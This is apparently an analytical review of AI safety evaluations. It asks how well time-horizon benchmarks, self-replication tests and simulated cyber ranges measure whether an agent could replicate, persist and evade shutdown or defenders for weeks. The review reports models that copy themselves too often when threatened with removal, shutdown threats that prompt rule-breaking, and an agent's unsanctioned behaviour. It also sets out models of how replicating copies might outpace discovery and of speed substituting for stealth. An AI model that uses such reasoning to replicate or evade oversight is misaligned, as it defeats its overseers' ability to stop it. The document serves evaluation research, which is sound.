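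METR's later work relies less on the old suite. To test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including training a small language model quickly in a restricted version of a public contest and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

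According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Longer tasks should reduce the uncertainty above 16 hours, but they would also have to include waits to provide any information about calendar time.

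### Messier work

Success on clean tasks may not carry over to messier real activities. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, novel situations and environments that change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In failed runs, they seemed to struggle most when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

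Agents' success rates nevertheless improved at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no plateau on the messier half. This is reasonable evidence that agents' progress is not limited to tidy problems. But even the messier tasks were self-contained and automatically scored, and an environment that changes during an hour of work still differs greatly from a company that changes its rules between the first application and the second.

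Measured time horizons also depend on the scoring method, and even more on the kind of work. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Follow-up research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent works from images of the screen. If that ratio held for a model with a 16-hour horizon in programming, its horizon for visual computer use would be between 10 and 24 minutes. An agent may therefore be much less capable of renting a server through web forms than its headline figure implies, unless it can use text commands instead.

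Data from inside AI companies give a rougher but more realistic comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. With a 16-hour horizon and *β* at 1, METR's curve would predict success rates of about 84% for a 3-hour task and 73% for a 6-hour one.

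Much of this gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI's task lengths are multiplied by five, the curve predicts 52% and 35%, close to what OpenAI observed. This match is suggestive at best, because the curve describes an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's agents may have had longer horizons. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved.

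Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates that, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are 41 and 33 times as long, and he argues that a tenfold difference between contractors and experts is too small to explain this gap. The gap is smaller for Mythos Preview's 4-hour horizon, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure, within the range METR found for contractors, and 27 times the Google figure, outside that range. Naam seems right that METR's horizons overstate what agents do with ordinary work in these companies, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the messiness of the work and how much to the choice of humans agents are compared with.

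Calendar time could also be part of the explanation, but it probably isn't the main one. OpenAI's agents succeeded most often at monitoring model training (79%) and least often at writing code for running and serving models (25%). Monitoring involves more waiting than most programming does. The comparison is weak because the tasks may differ in length and difficulty, but it gives no sign that waiting itself makes these agents fail. Training runs are also relatively easy to wait for, because their state is visible and they don't change depending on who is watching.

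### What long tasks reveal about coherence

Debugging provides the best case for treating time horizons as evidence about extended activity. An engineer who works on a stubborn fault for 16 hours has to remember which repairs failed, what each failure ruled out and why the current idea is still worth trying. An agent that forgets this will retry repairs that have already failed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies the measure on the grounds that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. If so, a rising horizon is largely a sign of better coherence.

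Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed by repeating unsuccessful actions in 12 runs, and o1 in only 2. Giving up too early became more common, rising from 8 runs to 16, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. An intrusion or a self-replication attempt would also fail if the agent forgot or ignored what it had already tried, and agents now make this mistake less often.

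Time horizons are therefore still relevant to long activities. An agent with a ten-minute horizon would be unlikely to plan and carry out a complicated intrusion, however long it waited between steps. A high horizon in the relevant kind of work shows that one obstacle has gone, while a low one is fairly good evidence of safety, at least where the activity cannot be split into small independent pieces.

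However, these tasks require coherence only over a short period. An agent working at six times human speed finishes a 16-hour debugging task in a single run of 2 hours and 40 minutes, so it never has to resume the work after days away, or even the next morning as a person would.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves interaction with other autonomous agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten society. That goes too far, given how closely human task time tracks success on METR's tasks. But the list does describe serious limitations for anyone concerned with covert activity, because the tasks rarely penalize mistakes enough to give an agent much reason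 to be careful, and they include no opponents for it to hide from.

Kwa illustrates the problem with a model that has a three-year horizon. This could mean that the model can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project without any feedback. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks with repeated interaction between the agent and a human. The same ambiguity affects a one-month horizon for self-replication. An agent might write all the necessary software in a day but not know how to reply when a cloud provider emails on day 9 to ask who is paying for the server.

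## Tests of autonomous replication

The question of what a one-month horizon would mean matters most for self-replication, because much of the task is staying in operation for that long. METR introduced the scenario in 2024 as "rogue replication". In a later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defines it as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade human attempts to shut it down. An agent could show in an afternoon that it can acquire a server, but a short test can cover only the first few hours of maintaining it and evading shutdown.

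AI companies used to give autonomous replication more weight in their safety policies. Air, Volkov and colleagues recount in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Anthropic at first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but has since removed it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a worrying result no longer delays a release.

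### The stages and their waits

The table below splits METR's definition into the stages of a plausible attempt. A model's weights are the large files of numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. The waits come from the earlier server example.

| Stage | External waits | Exposure to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a copy of the weights | Few, since a transfer takes minutes or hours | A transfer of 100 gigabytes or more can attract attention |
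| Earning money | Customers' replies, and payout holds of a week or more | Payment companies and their fraud teams review the account |
| Obtaining computing power | Identity checks and quota approvals, unless the agent takes over someone else's machine | A provider can close the account, and the owner of a hijacked machine can find the intruder |
| Surviving | Bills and renewals that keep coming back | Constant |
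| Growing | The waits of the earlier stages, once for each new copy | Each copy leaves more traces, but losing one no longer ends the activity |

An agent that steals its computing power avoids most of the waits, but it has to hide from the owner of every machine it uses. If it paid a cloud company instead, it would only have to look like an ordinary customer.

### Three kinds of test

Some evaluators test the stages as separate tasks. *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks scores on 11 of them. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) test copying in a single session. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a chain in which an agent breaks into a server, installs a copy of a model there and leaves the next break-in to that copy.

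| Test | Task | Models | One run | What the testers simplified or supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate steps, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power | Leading models from early 2023 to summer 2025 | One step | Simplified versions of the real actions | Best score rose from under 5% to over 60% |
| Raizada and colleagues | Five copying and persistence tasks | 8 | One attempt per task, with 1 GB of disk space | Machines and access | 26 of 40 attempts succeeded |
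| Zhang and colleagues | Keeping a service running under heavy load or under threat of removal | 21 | Ten trials per model in each of two settings | A cluster of machines, with access from the start | Over half the models tended to copy themselves too often |
| Air and colleagues | Breaking into a server and installing a working copy | 4 open-weight models and 6 from Anthropic and OpenAI | 30 to 60 minutes per copy | Easy targets without defences | 0% to 81%, depending on the model |

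### Separate tasks

The *RepliBench* tasks fall into four groups: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a 6.7% success rate per attempt gives a 50% chance of at least one success in ten.

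Even so, AISI reports a striking rise, from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years. The figures are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because they end in the summer of 2025 and the longest time horizons have grown at least sevenfold since then.

The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, the stages that in reality involve the most waiting and outside review. A simplified identity check shows whether an agent can supply the required information, but probably not whether its application would pass a real review. The models struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep access to the machines afterwards, which are the stages most relevant to whether an agent could last for weeks.

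AISI considers current models unlikely to self-replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the results come from controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk.

### Copying in a single session

Replication is much easier when the agent already has access to a machine it can copy itself to. In a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, summarised by Air and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target machine. Zhang and colleagues cite the same research group's finding that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate from start to finish, meaning from the instruction to a running copy. This does not include paying for the machine or keeping it.

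The *SOCK* tasks are simpler. They range from copying a file, to leaving a program running after the session ends, to placing a copy in a neighbouring container (an isolated compartment that behaves like a separate computer). The default settings allow about 10 megabytes of network traffic, and the weights that Air and colleagues used are about 119 gigabytes, so the agents were copying a small program rather than the model itself. Each task started fresh, with no memory of the others, and no copy had to make another copy. Raizada and colleagues left out earning money and acquiring computing power because these were too complex to simulate, although they regard both as central to the higher levels of persistence.

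Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed only two. Most of the tasks were routine, so refusals or a fault in the set-up seem likelier explanations for GPT-5's failures than a lack of skill. Each model attempted each task only once, which is too little data to identify the cause.

*SOCK* also has a scoring rule that works against patience. One factor in the score is

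$$V = \frac{1}{1+t/\tau},$$

where *t* is the time until the first copy exists and *τ* is a baseline for the task. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to *τ* to avoid dividing by zero.) This factor multiplies the whole score, so an agent that takes nine times the baseline keeps a tenth of what an instant copy would earn. The score has a separate factor for avoiding detection, but an agent that waited a day for a quiet moment would end up near zero. Outside the test, waiting might well be the better choice.

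Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents replicate without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster and had to keep that service healthy. In one setting, the service was overloaded and extra copies were a legitimate remedy. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials, but Qwen made more copies than it needed every time and Sonnet never did. In the other setting, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and Sonnet made too many copies in nine of ten trials while Qwen never did. An agent's restraint in one situation is therefore poor evidence of its restraint in another, which makes it hard to predict weeks of behaviour from one session.

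Zhang and colleagues also report that threatening a model with shutdown can lead it to break a restriction, but their evidence is thin. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials normally, in two when it was told not to use the cluster's resources, and in three when it was also told that failure would lead to its shutdown. The increase from two to three could easily be chance.

The removal process is the closest thing to an opponent in these single-session tests, but it is very weak. It reduces the number of copies in a given place and does not scan for the agent. In seven of ten trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its service to a separate deployment that the process did not threaten, which counted as completing the task. A human administrator might have found the new deployment the next morning.

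### From break-in to working copy

Air and colleagues tested more of the stages together than the other studies did. They gave the agent a single prompt and the address of a server with one easily exploited weakness. A run succeeded if the agent broke in, installed a model with its harness and got an answer from the copy. These were the results for five of the ten models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

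| Model | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 runs, while GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. GPT-5.4 refused in another 46 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring what an agent can do, particularly for open-weight models, since their users can train the refusals away.

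Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, but it installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than a copy of itself. It cannot copy itself because an agent that uses the model over the internet has no access to its weights. A weaker model would therefore have to carry out the next break-in. When Air and colleagues started copies of Qwen against a second and then a third target, the copies succeeded in 9% and 6% of runs, respectively. If every copy made just one attempt, a chain begun by Opus 4.6 would reach its third server less than once in 200 tries.

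The limit of one attempt per copy is arbitrary, however. At a 6% success rate, a copy that tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures. Air and colleagues attribute most late-stage failures to a full context window or to transfers that ran out of time. An agent with a week could repeat a transfer, so the short test may underestimate its ability to complete this part of the activity.

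Air and colleagues also ran a chain of replications on rented machines in four countries. From one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B produced three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, each taking over from the last. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The targets had no firewall, rate limits or intrusion detection. The researchers also gave every copy the address of a vulnerable server with a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The search that their experiment skipped could therefore take up most of the calendar time of a real attempt.

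### When copies outlast their discovery

The survival model from earlier covers a single intruder until somebody finds it. An agent with copies on other machines can lose one and keep running, so its survival depends on whether new copies appear faster than old ones disappear.

Suppose each copy produces another every *g* days on average and survives for *L* days on average. In the simplest model of such a population, in which both events happen at constant rates, the line of copies is certain to die out eventually if *g* is at least as large as *L*. Otherwise, the chance that a line starting from one copy dies out is

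$$P(\text{extinction}) = \frac{g}{L}.$$

With the 3% daily risk of discovery assumed earlier, *L* is 33 days. If finding and taking over a suitable server takes 10 days (another invented figure), the line has a 70% chance of continuing indefinitely, although a typical copy lasts only about a month. If it takes 40 days, the line always dies out.

In the experiment by Air and colleagues, *g* was about an hour because the next server was already available. They compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to discover an intrusion, and argue that copies would appear faster than defenders could remove them. This comparison is too favourable to the agent because it leaves out the search for targets and uses a detection time for human intruders, who do not usually run a large language model on the victim's hardware. Graphics processors are expensive and often busy, so an owner might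 notice within a day that someone else was using them.

Discoveries may not be independent either. A provider that recognised one copy could look for others like it and remove dozens at once. Air and colleagues report that their copies differed in how they transferred the weights and set up the new machine, which would make the others harder to find. But all of them ran the same family of models, presumably for the same purpose.

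Under the simple model, a line of copies could last for months even if no single copy stays coherent or hidden for that long, as long as each passes on a usable goal. In the rented-machine experiment, the agents forwarded the original prompt word for word. But three generations in an afternoon are too few to show what would happen after fifty, once expired passwords, half-finished work and notes from earlier copies had built up.

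### A verdict of "speculative"

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment.

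Uuk and colleagues assessed two studies of autonomous replication, one by Pan and colleagues and the original *RepliBench* paper by Black and colleagues. They rated both "reasonable" for measuring the right thing and "caution" on the other two points. They read the Pan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they can't. Under their rules, such a tie makes the overall verdict "speculative". They add that neither study shows sustained replication without human help through a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and obtaining more computing power.

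That last finding is more informative than the label. The two studies hardly contradict each other, since a model can be good at copying itself to a machine it already controls but poor at getting and keeping a machine. The tie also depends on which studies the reviewers included. They searched only up to August 2025, so the verdict doesn't cover the chain of break-ins from May 2026. Adding that experiment might raise the verdict to "weakly plausible", the next grade up, but it wouldn't supply the missing demonstration, because its agents faced no defenders and acquired no resources beyond machines that the researchers had prepared for them.

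Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of replication would release an agent that its makers might be unable to stop. Uuk and colleagues suggest that tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly if they closely match the real world.

### Failing a necessary part

If replication requires several abilities, an agent that lacks any one of them cannot replicate, however well it does on the rest. Evaluators can therefore use component tests to rule out replication without running the whole activity, which makes these tests cheap and safe.

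The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose there are *n* parts and the agent completes part *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* under the conditions of the full activity. Without any assumption about how the parts are related, the chance of completing all of them lies between these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all parts})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

An agent's chance of completing every part can't be higher than its lowest score on any single part. If it completes one part 2% of the time, it can complete the whole at most 2% of the time. High scores support much weaker conclusions. With four parts at 60% each, the chance of completing all of them could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and would be 13% if the parts were independent. At 90% each, the range is 60% to 90%.

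METR applied a similar argument to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the time horizons of OpenAI's models and estimated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for rogue replication, which would require an agent to perform complex operations reliably while law enforcement and fraud teams looked for it. One of METR's examples of a task that takes an expert more than 20 hours is setting up a language model server that keeps working when hardware fails. A copy that had to survive for months would need something like that, while the copy in the experiment by Air and colleagues only had to answer a request.

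A negative conclusion of this kind is justified only if the missing ability is necessary. An agent that fails an identity check can't rent a server in the ordinary way, but it might hijack one or find a human accomplice. Some agents in the break-in experiment downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, so an agent doesn't even need to get the weights out when the model is freely available. A convincing negative finding has to cover all the routes the agent could take.

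The test must also give the agent a fair chance, and even repeated failures don't rule out success. GPT-5's record of 0 successes in 47 attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, 20 independent attempts would probably include a success, as calculated above. To rule out replication over several weeks, evaluators therefore need to consider how many attempts fit into that time and whether a failed attempt would alert anyone.

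Negative findings also go out of date. Claude's success rate on the break-in task rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. METR limited its conclusion to six months and to models that followed the existing trend. The newest models are at the edge of what METR's old task suite can measure, so it can no longer show that they fall short of 20 hours. A new negative finding would need either longer tasks or a clear failure on some necessary part.

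Passing every task is weak evidence that an agent could last for weeks, mainly because none of the tasks tests this. A persistence task can show that an agent knows how to make a program restart. But the tester checks this soon afterwards and then deletes the environment, so the test doesn't show whether the program would still be running on day 20, after a software update and an unpaid bill.

Separate tasks also leave out the links between them. The name on the payment account has to match the one on the cloud account, but an agent that encounters the two accounts in unrelated tests never has to keep the names consistent. Such links can fail even in a one-hour run. In the runs with Qwen3.5-122B, one agent broke in and was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. The first agent took full control of the server in 30 runs but started the second in only 15 of them, and the second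 found the files it had to copy in 12 of those. Over several weeks, the same agent would face many more such hand-overs.

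## Simulated cyberattacks and the missing defenders

Cyber ranges include such hand-overs in a single test. A cyber range imitates an organisation's computer network, with many machines, accounts and security barriers, and the agent has to carry an attack from one stage to the next. AISI, whose replication tests kept the stages separate, has also built several ranges. Agents have completed attacks in these ranges that would take a person days, but no defenders were trying to catch them.

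### From a hidden flag to a whole network

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent looks for a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server. Software can mark the answer by checking whether the text matches. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk about the institute's plans, Ghanem explained that these challenges rarely involve more than a handful of machines, which can usually all reach one another, and that they contain few false leads. A cyber range divides its machines into separate zones, so the agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and use what it learns on one machine to get into another. Ghanem called much of this work "incredibly boring" for human competitors, which helps explain why challenge designers leave it out, but very valuable for learning how models behave.

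The extra difficulty shows in the results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest puzzles, each rated at eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. It completed a 20-hour range in six of ten attempts, even with up to 40 times as many tokens. The range's greater length may explain part of the gap, since AISI rates its longest puzzle at 12 hours.

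### The Last Ones

That 20-hour range is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, which is more than a model's context window can hold, so the harness condenses earlier text during the run.

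According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since three runs reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from its three complete runs.

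In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three for the earlier version of Mythos Preview to six for the newer one is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

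The agent starts inside the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in and some of the longest external waits, such as an intruder's wait for an employee to make a mistake. AISI rightly concludes from the April results only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access.

### When noise costs nothing

The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize agents for setting off security alerts. It scores them only on how many steps they complete, so a stealthy agent gets the same score as one that sets off every alert if both get equally far.

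The agent would also gain nothing by waiting. It could pause for three days and use almost no tokens, but there is no administrator whose attention might lapse. More active caution, such as checking how closely someone is monitoring a machine, would use tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so using tokens on caution would probably lower its score.

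A test like this can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a noisy agent completes an undefended range 60% of the time and sets off 200 alerts along the way, while a careful one completes it 40% of the time and sets off 5. (These numbers are invented.) If defenders follow up each alert with probability *q*, independently of the others, and any follow-up ends the attack, an agent that completes the undefended range with probability *w* and causes *N* alerts succeeds with probability

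$$P = w(1-q)^{N}.$$

At *q* = 1%, the noisy agent's chance falls from 60% to 8%, while the careful agent's falls only from 40% to 38%. The careful agent is more dangerous when defenders follow up more than about one alert in 480.

Testers could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate an agent, since one that makes a lot of noise in an undefended range might be able to work quietly if it had a reason to. They could learn something by installing monitoring that only counts alerts and reporting the count alongside success. Ghanem argued in 2025 that ranges need realistic defensive tools so that testers can see whether an agent triggers them, and said that avoiding detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. But the alert count wouldn't be much evidence of an agent's ability to hide unless the agent knew that alerts counted against it.

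Some evidence suggests that models can get better at attacking without getting much better at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, measured the two abilities separately with short challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of those on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Short challenges can't show how an agent would behave over a whole intrusion, but a rising score in an undefended range is not enough to infer better stealth.

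### Two hours with some defenders

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes some opposition to the attacker. The benchmark contains eight imitation company networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the attack. The agent gets the address of an entry point and has to take over as many machines as it can. Antivirus software protects some of the networks, and in some a second agent acts as a defender, watching for suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins and responding to it.

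| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | An exposed entry machine |
| Limit on one run | 100 million tokens | 500 steps and two hours |
| Opposition | None | Antivirus software or a simulated defender in some ranges |
| Score | Steps completed in one attack | Machines taken over |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attacks completed | 31.7% |

GPT-5.5's two similar-looking results measure different things. In The Last Ones, it carried out the entire attack in three of ten runs. The 31.7% is an average rate of partial progress, which Liu and colleagues describe as far from full compromise. When they told the agent which weaknesses to look for, the rate rose to 46.3%. GPT-5.5 still came well ahead of the other five models, the best of which, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 15.0%.

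The time limit on each run also penalizes waiting. An agent could wait for an hour with a single command, which would use only 0.2% of its 500 steps but half of its two hours. GPT-5.5's runs already lasted 85 minutes on average, so an agent that waited for the defender to lose interest would soon have run out of time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets might raise success rates.

The benchmark tests persistence in a compressed form. Some machines restart periodically during the session, and the agent loses its access unless it has arranged a way back in. The agent must therefore prepare for an interruption that might come only every few weeks in a real company. But persistence is a required technique in only one of the eight networks, and a two-hour session is too short to test whether an agent's access would survive a month of software updates and password changes.

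The agents often recovered quickly when antivirus software removed a tool they had installed, but they repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy services meant to reveal intruders) and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth remains an open challenge for agents. That is probably right for these models under these conditions, although the score counts machines rather than alerts, and only some of the networks had a defender who could react.

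A simulated defender in a short session can be both weaker and stronger than a real one. It has at most two hours of records, so it cannot connect an odd login today with another three weeks ago. But it may also have few false alarms to sort through. Suppose a real company's monitoring raises 1,000 false alarms a day and its analysts have time to examine 100 alerts, chosen at random. If an intruder causes one alert, there is about a 10% chance that an analyst examines it. In a range without ordinary users, that alert might be the only one of the day. A realistic defended range would therefore have to simulate ordinary activity that can hide an intruder, as well as a defender.

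### Hardened but not defended

In April 2026 AISI said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity) and real-time incident response. In July it said its ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports results from AISI's hardest range so far, but this work fulfills only part of the April plan.

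Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The goal is to obtain the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range ran automated endpoint protection, which could block an action, but had no security team and no human or AI incident response to investigate why the action had happened.

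Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. The results were very different from that:

| Model | Successful runs | Median agent runtime | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

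The five hours in the headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, but even that would be a large improvement over a model released only months earlier, which failed every attempt. Irregular's evasion scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ by one point, so the jump on Zero Energy does not seem to come from greater stealth.

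The runs are also good evidence that agents can stay coherent through long, unbroken work. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days, during which the model had to form hypotheses, test them and keep track of what it had ruled out. But the agents never had to wait on anything external, or return to the network after a week away.

Several other conditions made the attack easier. The range had no cloud services or real users, an important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A network set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials and that AISI ran every test with the internet off. This was a reasonable precaution, since in July AISI had identified unsanctioned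 behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber evaluation.

AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget or a better harness could improve the results, but they are a floor only for what these models can do in that network. Against a company with a competent security team, the success rate could be much lower than 100%. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

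AISI has also used frontier models in a defended environment, a staging version of its own research platform. Over two weeks, staff and the models found several real problems, including a fault in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But staff were using the models to find weaknesses to repair, so the exercise did not test whether an agent working alone could stay hidden.

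Only some of the results that AISI announced as future work in April have appeared. Zero Energy added hardening and endpoint protection, but not the planned real-time incident response. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Those changes would improve the test of technical skill but would not add defenders who respond to the attack.

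Calendar time may be one obstacle to going further. Ghanem says AISI often has only a short window to test a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Runs of 15 hours fit into four days if several take place at once, but to test an intrusion that had to stay hidden from a security team for a month, AISI would have to simulate the passing weeks and everything the team would have noticed in them.

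### Labour and exposure

A rough comparison for the 20 hours of The Last Ones is dwell time, the time real intruders spend in a network before discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts Mandiant's global median for 2025 at 14 days, or 336 hours, up from 11 days the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods on devices that the usual security tools don't cover. The median is still far below that of 2015, which a news report reposted by Fixed Intel gives as 146 days.

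These figures measure different things, so their ratio of 17 does not show how much longer a real intrusion takes than the simulated one. The 20 hours are the time a human would spend working on the task. Dwell time counts every hour the network is exposed, day and night, whether or not the intruder is doing anything.

The labour an attack takes and the intruder's dwell time can change independently. An intruder who does 20 hours of work and then listens quietly for 100 days has used the same labour as one who leaves at once, but has been exposed to detection for much longer. Five people who divide the same work might finish within an afternoon. Better monitoring can halve the dwell time without reducing the work the attack takes. The 14-day figure also doesn't measure how long intruders needed, because many may have reached their goal on the second day and some may never have reached it.

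A more useful comparison is between the time the attacker needs to reach the goal and the time the defenders need to stop the attack. The defenders' time is the detection lag, from an unauthorised act to its discovery, plus the time they then take to respond. A range without defenders provides only the attacker's time.

### Speed in place of stealth

If an agent reaches its goal before anyone responds, it hardly matters how easy it was to detect. AISI allows for this possibility when it says, in Mathur's report, that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a security team. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

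A rough calculation makes speed look like a very good substitute for stealth. If the chance of discovery were the same in every hour, a median dwell time of 336 hours would give an intruder a chance of staying undiscovered for *h* hours of

$$P(\text{undiscovered}) = 2^{-h/336}.$$

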